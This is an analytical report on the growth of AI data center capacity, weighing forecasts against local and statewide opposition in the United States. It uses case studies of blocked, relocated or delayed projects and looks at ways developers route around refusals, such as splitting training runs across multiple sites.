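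The same calculation affects where companies build. In the model, the United States is the second most attractive of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, but it falls to fifth with an extra year's delay. The ranking leaves out the war in Iran, and even a short war could put the Emirates behind the United States.

### Capacity running, under construction and planned

Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 GW of AI data centers at the start of 2026. Ordinary data centers, which store files and run websites, add a good deal more. Goldman Sachs expects US data centers of all kinds to reach roughly 95 GW by the end of 2027, more than double the level two years earlier.

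The data center capacity under construction is large compared with what exists. The IEA used satellite measurements to identify 93 large "AI factories" that will together need around 50 GW, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 GW under construction and forecast that more than 50 GW will open in 2027 alone, which they say is about as much as the whole world had built up to 2024. They cite 40 campuses due in 2027, which total more than 24 GW and are mostly more than half finished.

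The IEA expects far less growth, with 120 GW of new capacity by the end of the decade, less than two and a half times what SemiAnalysis forecasts for one year. Some of the gap may exist because some counts cover only the power that reaches the computers, while others include cooling. Most of it is probably disagreement about how fast companies can build.

Plans are a poor guide to either number. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) lists almost 1,500 large data centers in the pipeline worldwide, with about 45 GW to come in the United States. Requests to connect large users to US grids total more than 1,000 GW. In Texas alone they exceed 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. But developers often file several requests for one project, or file before they have land or a customer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues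 report that two thirds of data center requests are dropped when utilities ask for payment.

Computing capacity grows faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At 2.6-fold growth, a one-time loss of a tenth of its capacity sets a company back just under six weeks, compared with eight weeks in the earlier example, where capacity doubled each year.

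America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and worldwide spending will be almost $1 trillion. Tenants signed just under $1 trillion of binding data center leases between January and October, according to SemiAnalysis, although the same article's headline gives $1.3 trillion. These leases make it expensive for a company to abandon its plans, but they don't guarantee that the data center will open on time.

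This spending gives a rough check on the forecast for 2027. Building 50 GW would cost $2.5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt, or $1.6 trillion at about $32 billion per gigawatt, the cost of Amazon's site in New Carlisle. Some of the 50 GW will power cheaper, ordinary servers, and owners can fill a building gradually. Even so, spending would have to rise far above the 2026 level, or some finished buildings would stand partly empty.

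### Forecasts and what opened

In the spring of 2026, news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the data centers planned for that year in the United States. The claim came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due was under construction. The Register later reported a similar count from the investment bank Jefferies, though its totals were twice as large. Jefferies also found that as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 had no substantial construction.

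| Who counts | Due in the United States in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 12 GW | about 5 GW under construction |
| Jefferies | 24 GW | 12 GW under construction |
| Goldman Sachs | 13.6 GW | scheduled |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 21 GW | forecast |

The American Public Power Association has published Goldman Sachs figures showing that developers added 8.5 GW in 2025, up from 6.4 GW the year before. If only the 12 GW that Jefferies found under construction opened in 2026, half of the capacity planned for that year would be late, but additions would still be about 40% higher than in 2025. The schedules are so ambitious that developers can miss them and still add a record amount of capacity. Goldman's figure for 2027, 36.3 GW, is more than four times what developers added in 2025.

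Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's count consists largely of heavily publicized projects by inexperienced developers. One company advertised a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that the two largest builders alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for what the largest cloud companies will have built by the end of 2026 by only about 1%. The forecast is stable, but its accuracy can't be checked until the year is over.

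Individual cases support the distinction between experienced and inexperienced builders, though there are too few to measure it. OpenAI's partners had the first 147 megawatts in Abilene powered within thirteen months. The New Jersey site had about 25 of its promised 100 megawatts in December 2025. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025, but that October several buildings at its campus in Denton, Texas, still had no cooling equipment. The company blamed permits, bad weather and a redesign for newer chips.

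The investor Brad Gerstner has guessed that about 25 GW of data center capacity will open in 2027, half of SemiAnalysis's forecast. That looks too low, because the 40 most advanced campuses would nearly reach 25 GW by themselves. Reaching 50 GW depends on hundreds of other sites, which all need transformers, workers and chips in the same year.

### The binding step at the end of 2026

Electricity most often determines when a single large site in the United States can open. The best evidence is what companies do to get it sooner. They pay more for on-site generation, put down deposits years ahead and give up backup power. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now". The IEA's findings also support this, and Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, summarizes them by calling grids, not chips, the real bottleneck.

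It is less clear what limits the world's total compute. BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research group, estimated that chip sales would justify 207 GW of new data centers in the United States between 2023 and 2033, but that energy constraints would keep 63 GW of that from being built. Forecasters have so far underestimated how much power developers could find, however. BNEF has since raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035, from 106 GW in December 2025 to 194 GW seven months later, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026).

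SemiAnalysis thinks that memory and processors may become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028 because so many data centers are about to open. The clearest sign of a power shortage would be chips sitting in warehouses, and the clearest sign of a chip shortage would be powered buildings standing empty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe warehoused chips as a future possibility, which suggests that the two shortages are now fairly close in severity. Electricity is probably still the tighter constraint at the end of 2026, but chips could well become tighter within a year.

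The effect of blocking a site to slow AI depends on whether electricity or chips are the constraint. While electricity is the constraint, a site with power is hard to replace, so losing it reduces the world's total computing. Once chips are the constraint, the chips meant for a blocked site can go to another site with spare power, and the total barely changes.

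## What local opposition has blocked or delayed

By late 2026, local opposition had delayed only a small part of the data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2027. It threatens much more of the capacity due in 2028, because several state governments have also begun to withhold permits. News reports count moratoriums or add up the announced value of projects, but neither figure directly measures how much computing capacity will arrive late.

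### How many moratoriums there are

Local governments passed 173 data center moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to a chart in Davis and Olson's Axios report, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026). Most moratoriums last 6 to 12 months. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most of them as pauses that give officials time to write development standards, rather than outright bans. Many of these places had no zoning rules for data centers when the first developer arrived.

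Published totals of local data center restrictions range from 54 to more than 600, partly because they date from different months. In June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported more than 300 moratoriums and bans since 2023. By October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) put the figure at nearly 500 towns, cities and counties. Both totals include permanent bans, and much of the increase probably comes from measures passed over the summer.

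Counts of moratoriums still in force are lower. Deseret News (2026) reported that 69 jurisdictions had moratoriums in April and four more had permanent bans. Another tracker, described in Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, listed 55 active moratoriums that month and 183 by early August.

The totals also depend on what each tracker includes. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) covers moratoriums on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining as well as data centers. Its April inventory lists 222 measures, of which 148 were in force, 24 were pending and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), based on a search of meeting records from more than 9,000 cities and counties, counts 632 jurisdictions with "concrete action", including places where a council member had only introduced an ordinance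 or staff had begun a study.

Counts differ partly because some groups searched more thoroughly than others. S&P Global reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found 54 local moratoriums in late July, less than a third of the number on Interconnected's tracker about a week later. No central register exists, and Bommarito warns that the situation changes almost weekly.

These counts show how fast opposition has spread, but they are a poor measure of its effect on computing. For example, four Indiana counties had passed moratoriums by April, and none of them had a data center. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the only projects planned there were at an early stage.

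### The value of blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted dollar figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. According to its *Data center opposition has consolidated*, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The group's figures for other periods appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) for the spring of 2025, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) for 2025 as a whole.

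| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average value per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | – | $156 billion | – |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The total value of blocked or delayed projects varies widely from quarter to quarter. A single quarter accounted for 63% of the 2025 total, and the value fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026. A few very large projects can determine whether a quarter sets a record. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in early 2026, from 396 to 833, then grew by only ten in the following three months.

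A bigger problem is that the total combines blocked and delayed projects, so a $5 billion project that opens six months late counts as much as one that never opens. The only published split is for Data Center Watch's first estimate, which ran to March 2025. *The $64 Billion Backlash* (Crosley, 2026) divides that estimate into $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. If the same proportions held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects that quarter and delayed about $93 billion. A delay costs the owner much less than a cancellation. In the Carnegie researchers' model, a one-year delay costs about 5.5% of a site's value.

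Dollar values are also a poor measure of computing capacity. At a total cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion corresponds to 2.6 GW if developers included chips in the values they announced. If they counted only land, buildings and power equipment, which make up about a fifth of the cost, the same amount corresponds to 13 GW.

Many of the projects that local opposition blocked might never have opened anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project reasonably likely to go ahead once it has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power and the necessary permits. They found that nearly all the well-known cancellations, including a withdrawal in Prince William County, Virginia, and several rejected rezonings in Georgia, involved projects with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a campus of up to 400 megawatts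 in Texas, with the first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. It has announced nothing since. The campus would have appeared in the statistics as blocked if a county had rejected it.

Opposition is often only one of several reasons a data center is blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch includes resistance from state governments as well as residents. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites a Sightline Climate estimate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 may be late, but that estimate also includes delays from power shortages and permit problems. Tighter financing has since become another cause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. If a developer dropped a project after a hostile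 hearing that autumn, it may be hard to tell whether the cause was opposition or a lack of financing.

The dollar totals also leave out some of the effects of opposition. Large developers hold land in several places and often give up on a site quietly before any public vote, so the loss never becomes news. A broker at the real estate company JLL told Fortune that opponents of seven or eight recent deals had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs. Other developers may never propose a site because they expect opposition.

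For these reasons, the Data Center Watch figures are better evidence of how common opposition is than of how much capacity it removes. The 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026 were more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter. A developer who proposes a large data center in the United States should now expect organized opposition.

### Why most moratoriums have delayed little

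Measuring the effect on capacity requires checking each project separately, which SemiAnalysis did in September 2026. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about 20 GW of planned capacity was in areas with local restrictions, but only 1.5 GW of it faced a delay. An October update put the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, all in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

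So 89% of the capacity in these areas was probably still on schedule. A moratorium may not delay a project if it doesn't cover the site, stops a kind of permit that the developer already has or doesn't need, or expires before the developer needs the approval. For example, a six-month pause in zoning decisions usually won't delay a project that must wait three years for a grid connection.

Nobody has published a comparable audit to check this one against, and SemiAnalysis's estimate of delayed capacity rose by half in about a month. Still, moratoriums usually stop new applications for a limited time, which is consistent with the conclusion. The effect would be much larger only if many advanced projects needed the same local approval during the same few months.

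Longer pauses are harder to wait out. Montgomery County, Maryland, stopped issuing permits for 18 months for any data center or group of data centers with a combined monthly demand of at least 25 megawatts. Almost 40 local governments in Georgia have approved some form of moratorium, according to a Georgia Tech count reported in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Some of these moratoriums last into 2027.

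Courts may shorten some moratoriums. In Imperial County, California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data center has sued over the county's emergency moratorium. The developer argues that an emergency measure requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that opposition from residents isn't one. At a hearing in July, the judge pressed the county to name the irreparable harm that justified the moratorium.

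WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, which describes the case, also notes that the rules a county writes during a pause may matter more than the pause. Noise limits, water limits and minimum distances from homes remain in force after the moratorium ends. An audit of current delays does not capture the effect of these rules.

### Project Jupiter and other sites for frontier AI

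Public records rarely say whether a planned data center would train frontier models, serve users or run ordinary business software. Size is a rough guide, since the largest training runs need very large sites. The average project that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 had an announced value of about $1.7 billion, one twentieth of the cost of the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Most of these projects were therefore probably too small to be a frontier developer's main training site, though a few could have been much larger than the average. Many could have served users or generated training data.

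The three projects that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay average almost 800 megawatts each. That is large enough for frontier training, so they could matter more to AI development than you would expect from only three projects.

Project Jupiter, Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI, is the clearest case of a long delay to a site for a frontier developer. Its first power has slipped to 2029. The immediate reason is the lack of a gas pipeline, but opponents also slowed the approvals. The state received about 7,155 comments on the original gas plants. In March 2026, it ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision, citing the comments and the company's plan to change its application.

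Environmental groups also intervened in the federal review of the pipeline. In April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, filed their own protest because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on the project. The pipeline company had until May 13 to resolve the problem but missed the deadline, so it lost access to the faster approval process and the route went to the full review. The company has since told regulators that no workable alternative exists.

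It is impossible to say how much of the delay would have happened without local opposition. The developers designed their first power plants to stay just below a pollution threshold, which invited scrutiny, and any plan would have needed a new pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can add months to each permit and hearing. At Jupiter, those months were added to an already tight schedule.

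The October audit's 2.3 GW covers only projects in areas with moratoriums, so it excludes delays like Jupiter's, which came from other permits. Opposition has therefore delayed more capacity than moratoriums alone have, but nobody has published a reliable total.

### Statewide pauses

In April 2026, Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have made Maine the first state to ban large data centers. The bill would have paused projects of 20 megawatts or more until 2027. The veto made national news but had almost no effect on computing, because developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in the state.

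New York imposed the first statewide pause three months later. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses, for up to a year, certain state environmental permits for new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* notes that the order is separate from a bill in the legislature that would cover sites above 20 megawatts. Even if the order delayed one gigawatt of capacity, that would be only 2% of the 50 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open worldwide in 2027.

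Texas is far more important, because SemiAnalysis expects it to account for almost 30% of the US capacity that opens in 2028. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data center project waiting for a grid connection and to approve no more until they had finished. Texas Tribune reports that more than 1,800 projects were in the queue, with requests totaling 474 GW. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

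The audit covers developers' owners, water supply, tax breaks and plans to generate their own power. It does not affect data centers already in operation, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. It may help serious projects if it removes speculative ones from the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated in June that 311 GW of the requests then pending in Texas came from "phantom" data centers that nobody would build. Speculative filings had already slowed after a 2025 law required developers to prove they controlled the land and to pay at least $100,000 for a grid study.

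In the meantime, the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has paused its review of large projects. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, advises companies whose contracts depend on connection dates to check what happens under those contracts if the law changes or a project ends early. A developer can therefore lose its financing or its customer because of a pause, even if regulators later approve the connection.

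In a second order, on September 21, Texas stopped issuing environmental permits for data centers, including the air permits that developers need to burn gas on site. Until then, a developer who couldn't get a grid connection could build its own power plant. Together, the two orders block both routes for any project that still needs approval. Oregon took a similar step on October 9, when it expanded an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water-discharge permits. The freeze ends on July 1, 2027.

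State pauses are much more likely than county moratoriums to delay advanced projects, because developers often get local zoning approval early but may need a state air permit or grid approval much later, after they have paid for land and equipment.

### What the November elections changed

Barkin and colleagues reviewed the 20 nominees for governor in ten important states before the elections of November 3, 2026. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and eleven wanted to attach conditions, with both parties fairly evenly split. Developers have to wait out a pause, but they can usually proceed under conditions by paying for grid upgrades, changing the cooling system or no longer asking local officials to sign secrecy agreements.

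In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) of Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause on new data centers. These states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, including 88.4 GW in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unexpectedly defeated Governor Greg Abbott. States with another 69.2 GW elected governors who want to change tax breaks or other rules but haven't backed a pause.

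The 41% in Thomas's title greatly overstates what a pause could delay in the next two years. It implies a national pipeline of about 385 GW, roughly six times what SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028. Much of that capacity is due later, and some will probably never exist. Barkin and colleagues calculated that if every candidate who favored a pause won, those candidates' states would contain about 30 GW of capacity scheduled for 2028. That is still almost half the national total for the year, but some of those projects already have the permits they need.

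The length of the pauses will depend partly on state legislatures. Hinojosa wants to stop all approvals until Texas passes laws that give communities a say, protect household electricity bills and end tax breaks for data centers. Republicans, who still control the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, could refuse to pass those laws, but a stalemate might keep the pause in place. The governor could continue the freeze without a new law because Abbott began it on executive authority.

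In Ohio, where developers have announced 21.9 GW of data center capacity that is not yet under construction, Amy Acton won the governor's race after promising a moratorium that would exempt projects that use union labor, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. Acton has not said whether she would impose it by executive order, and Republicans kept both chambers of the legislature. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new data center construction. Democrats also won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which the state's main utility supplies data centers, so they can tighten those terms even without a moratorium.

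### Delay compared with construction

Davis and Olson conclude that the buildout "surges on" despite the opposition. The figures for 2027 support them.

| Capacity | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in areas with local moratoriums, October 2026 | 21 | Tom's Hardware |
| Of this, likely to be late | 2.3 | Tom's Hardware |
| Due to open in the United States in 2027 | 38 | Tom's Hardware |
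| Due to open worldwide in 2027 | more than 50 | Barkin and colleagues |
| Under construction in the United States, November 2026 | 56.7 | Thomas |
| Due to open in the United States in 2028 | 62.2 | Barkin and colleagues |
| Planned in the nine states whose governors back a pause | 158.6 | Thomas |

If all 2.3 GW had been due in 2027, losing it would cut that year's US additions by 6% and worldwide additions by less than 5%. Developers would still open about four times as much capacity in the United States as they did in 2025. SemiAnalysis's forecast may well be too high, but the usual reasons for doubting it are shortages of power, equipment and money. About three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the 20 leading states in 2027 is already under construction, and a new moratorium is least likely to stop projects at that stage.

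The small effect in 2027 is weak evidence about the effect in later years. A large data center takes about two years to build once it has its main permits, so most projects due in 2027 had begun before moratoriums became common. *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* (Morales, 2026) reports that the effects of bans will appear only years later. In its forecast, US capacity nearly doubles by 2028, or nearly triples if sites at risk of delay are included, so roughly half of the possible growth is at those sites.

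Most projects due in 2028 have not started construction, and Barkin and colleagues call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. About 18 GW of data center capacity should open in Texas in 2028. If it would have opened at a steady rate, and a freeze of up to a year delayed every project by its full length, each month of the freeze would push 1.5 GW past the end of 2028.

| When Texas resumes issuing permits | Length of freeze | Capacity that moves from 2028 to 2029 | Share of US capacity due in 2028 |
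|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | about 3 months | 4.5 GW | 7% |
| End of the legislative session, May 2027 | about 8 months | 12 GW | 19% |
| When new laws take effect, late summer 2027 | about 12 months | 18 GW | 29% |

These are close to worst cases, because some projects already have their permits and others have time to spare. Projects that slip from 2027 into 2028 would also offset part of the loss in 2028. But Hinojosa's victory makes the first row less likely. ERCOT aimed to file its audit on December 10, but filing it does not restart permits, and Hinojosa, who takes office as governor in January, wants legislation first. Even the middle case would delay about five times as much capacity as SemiAnalysis attributed to all the local moratoriums in October.

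## Where computing capacity goes when a site is refused

Refusing a data center reduces the world's computing capacity only if nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere in time. Developers can move to another town, but some have found another way to build on the same land.

### Winning approval for the same land

Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community of 2,277 people, voted 4–1 in September 2025 against rezoning 575 acres for a data center. According to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*, the developer, Related Digital, sued two days later, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unfairly limiting what owners can build on their land. The two sides filed a settlement on October 15 that let the project go ahead.

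The township's refusal lasted about five weeks. The terms that Planet Detroit (2025) lists include $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Michigan Township Opposition Fails to Stop OpenAI Data Center* (2026) puts the project at $16 billion and 1.4 GW, so these payments total less than 0.1% of its cost. In June 2026 Oracle (2026) celebrated construction of the site, which is now part of OpenAI's Stargate program.

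The developer of Project Blue, a large data center planned just outside Tucson, went ahead with the project after the city council unanimously refused to annex the land in August 2025. Many observers thought the refusal would end the project, the Arizona Daily Star reported, because the cooling water and an 18-mile pipeline needed the council's approval and the land sale was conditional on annexation. But Pima County had already approved the rezoning and the sale. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, waived the annexation condition and relied on the county's approval, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

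Tucson's refusal may still have delayed Beale considerably. Before the vote, a City of Tucson (2025) fact sheet gave 2027 as the earliest opening date for the first phase. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that Beale now says it could finish that phase by the end of 2028. That is one to two years later, although the first date was a best case and other problems may explain part of the delay.

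According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers who expect to lose a vote commonly file a modified design or look for land outside any city, where they need fewer approvals.

### Another town, or more buildings on approved land

In August 2025 the developer CRG withdrew a plan for 440 acres in St. Charles, Missouri, after residents protested. About three months later the city of Festus, also near St. Louis, annexed 240 acres for a possible CRG data center (KCUR, *Data center developer looks to another Missouri town after debacle*, 2025). CRG tentatively planned to begin preliminary work there in November 2026, 15 months after leaving St. Charles (Carbery, *Data center work tentatively on tap; CRG president gives Festus project update*, 2026). If those 15 months are the full delay, the site would lose about 7% of its value under the Carnegie researchers' model. Opponents have sued over the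 Festus project, and the next hearing is set for December 10 (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

A developer that loses one site can also lose the next. Diode Ventures gave up a 515-acre campus in Charles City County, Virginia, in August 2025 after facing opposition (Janney, 2025, *Developer pulls out of massive Charles City County data center*). In July 2026 it also dropped a project in East Texas because it could not meet Governor Abbott's development standards, Texas Tribune (2026) reported. A developer linked to a proposal in Lordstown, Ohio, was also refused in Pekin, Illinois, according to The Business Journal.

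A company that already owns approved land can avoid much of this risk. Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after about 40 people spoke against it at a public meeting, and said it would look for another site in the area, Urban Milwaukee reported. In January 2026 nearby Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data centers on land the company already owned and that was zoned for industry, according to FOX6 News' *Microsoft data centers; Mount Pleasant approves expansion plan*. Expanding there saves the time and cost of buying and rezoning land, but the extra buildings still need enough electricity.

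It is hard to tell whether Mount Pleasant replaced Caledonia. Microsoft said leaving Caledonia did not affect its work in Mount Pleasant, so it may have planned to build there anyway. An expansion makes up for a refused site only if the company would not otherwise have built it, or would have built it later.

### Memphis and the power plant across the state line

xAI, now part of SpaceX, kept its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and put the gas plant that powers it in Southaven, Mississippi. It later chose Southaven for an additional data center. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* is therefore only partly right that the project met opposition in Memphis and then "was moved across the state line" to Mississippi.

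xAI had already angered residents by running gas turbines at its first Memphis site. In May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, said that the new project would have no turbines in the city. xAI then bought a former Duke Energy power plant just over the border, according to SemiAnalysis, and Mississippi regulators gave it temporary approval to run turbines there. Electricity crosses the state line easily, so the company needed a willing neighbor only for the part of the project that caused the most trouble.

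The Colossus 2 data center has had no visible delay. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and the first 239 megawatts of computing to that October. By June 2026 the site had 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects a third building to raise the total to 1,531 megawatts by February 2027, at an added cost of about $22 billion.

Generating power on site let xAI avoid the kind of wait for a grid connection that Cleanview puts at more than five years in Virginia and the PJM region. But portable turbines waste heat that an ordinary combined-cycle plant uses to generate more electricity. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that combined-cycle plants can be about 1.5 times as efficient, so the portable turbines burn up to 50% more gas for the same electricity. The article also cites a Cleanview estimate that an AI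 data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening the first 239 megawatts a year early would bring in $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion.

The main limit on this approach is the need for an air permit. Mississippi let xAI run portable turbines for up to a year without one. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued in April, arguing that the turbines together formed a power plant that needed a permit. The Justice Department sided with xAI, telling the court that a shutdown would threaten national security. When the first turbines reached the one-year limit, the state let 13 of them run until the end of 2026 because the permanent plant was late. A less friendly state could have stopped them. Texas, for example, froze air permits for data centers in September.

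### How eight contested projects ended

The largest canceled project was Digital Gateway, a plan for 22 million square feet of data centers beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. An opponent estimated that it would have needed 3 to 6 GW. The county approved it in December 2023, but courts voided the rezonings in a dispute over whether the county had given proper public notice. Compass Datacenters had abandoned its half by May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error*, 2026), and QTS dropped its appeal in July (Soisson, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*, 2026). By then voters had removed the board members who supported the project.

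No single project has taken Digital Gateway's place. An analyst quoted in *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (All Virginia News, 2026) says scarce power and local opposition are pushing investment inland, toward Texas and the Midwest.

Opposition can also shrink a plan. Residents of Box Elder County, Utah, feared that the Stratos project would drain water from the Great Salt Lake, and its developer halved the plan before construction, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). The original plan covered nearly three times the area of Manhattan, so even half that area could take many years to fill.

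| Project | Obstacle | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | Township refused rezoning | Under construction on the same land |
| Project Blue, Arizona | Tucson refused annexation | Under construction on the same land, one to two years behind the first target |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Opposition to gas turbines | Running, with its power plant in Mississippi |
| CRG, Missouri | Protests in St. Charles | Moved to Festus, where a lawsuit continues |
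| Microsoft, Wisconsin | Protests in Caledonia | Company is expanding nearby |
| Stratos, Utah | Protests over water | Half the planned size |
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Courts voided the rezonings | Dead, no known replacement |
| Diode Ventures, Virginia and Texas | Local opposition, then state standards | Withdrawn in both states |

Three of the eight projects went ahead on their developers' chosen sites, two companies turned to other land nearby, one project was scaled down, and two were abandoned. These are well-publicized cases, so the proportions may not hold for refused projects in general. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that cancellations usually come before anyone has invested in physical infrastructure, so many canceled projects have nothing to move.

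Projects with a known frontier developer did better than the rest. Saline lost about five weeks and Colossus 2 apparently lost none. The important exception is Project Jupiter, OpenAI's campus in New Mexico, which was delayed because its developers could not find a substitute for the gas pipeline.

### Newer chips in existing buildings

A company can also add computing without a new site by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more work per watt. The first 239 megawatts at Colossus 2 run about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which Epoch AI counts as equal to 278,000 of the older H100s, or about 1,160 per megawatt. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt runs about 780 of them. Refitting an H100 building with GB200s therefore yields about 1.5 times as much computing from the same electricity.

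Replacing a whole refused site by refitting old buildings is expensive because each refit adds only modest capacity. A new 100-megawatt site with GB200 chips would provide 116,000 H100-equivalents. Refitting 100 megawatts of old capacity adds only 38,000, so the company would have to refit about 300 megawatts and buy three times as many chips. At Colossus 2's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, 80% of it for computer equipment, the refit would cost about $9 billion, compared with $4 billion for the new site. Selling or reusing the old chips would narrow the gap.

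Some existing buildings cannot house newer chips, which produce more heat per rack and often need liquid cooling. Scientific American reports that constructing a new building can be more efficient than retrofitting an old one. Companies replace aging chips anyway, so much of the computing capacity gained from upgrades would arrive whether or not a county refused a new site.

### One training run across several sites

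A developer who cannot get permission or power for one very large site can try to divide a training run among smaller ones. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, the sites exchange the adjustments they have computed for every parameter, average them, and continue with the same updated model.

The exchange takes a lot of network capacity. If a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, every site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 trillion bits a second takes 1.6 seconds to send this. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the run becomes 8% slower, or less if the chips keep calculating during the transfer. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

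Developers already split training across data centers. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, across several of them. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its sites in Mount Pleasant and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart. xAI counts its planned Southaven data center together with its Memphis sites as about 2 GW of training compute, according to a statement from the Mississippi governor's office.

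Sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its adjustments. An ordinary network link is then enough, but DeepMind's original experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones.

Splitting a training run across sites lets a developer use five 200-megawatt data centers instead of a single one-gigawatt data center. Each site needs a smaller grid connection and may attract less attention. But the developer needs five sets of permits and fast fiber between the sites, so splitting helps most when many places will accept a medium-sized data center.

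### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Three cities restricted data centers well before the current American moratoriums, so their experience shows what happens over several years.

| City | Pause began | Pause ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019 | January 2022 | Government awarded limited capacity by competition, starting with about 80 megawatts in 2023 |
| Dublin | Late 2021 | December 2025 | New centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand |
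| Amsterdam | July 2019 | Mid-2020 | City limited where and how much companies could build |

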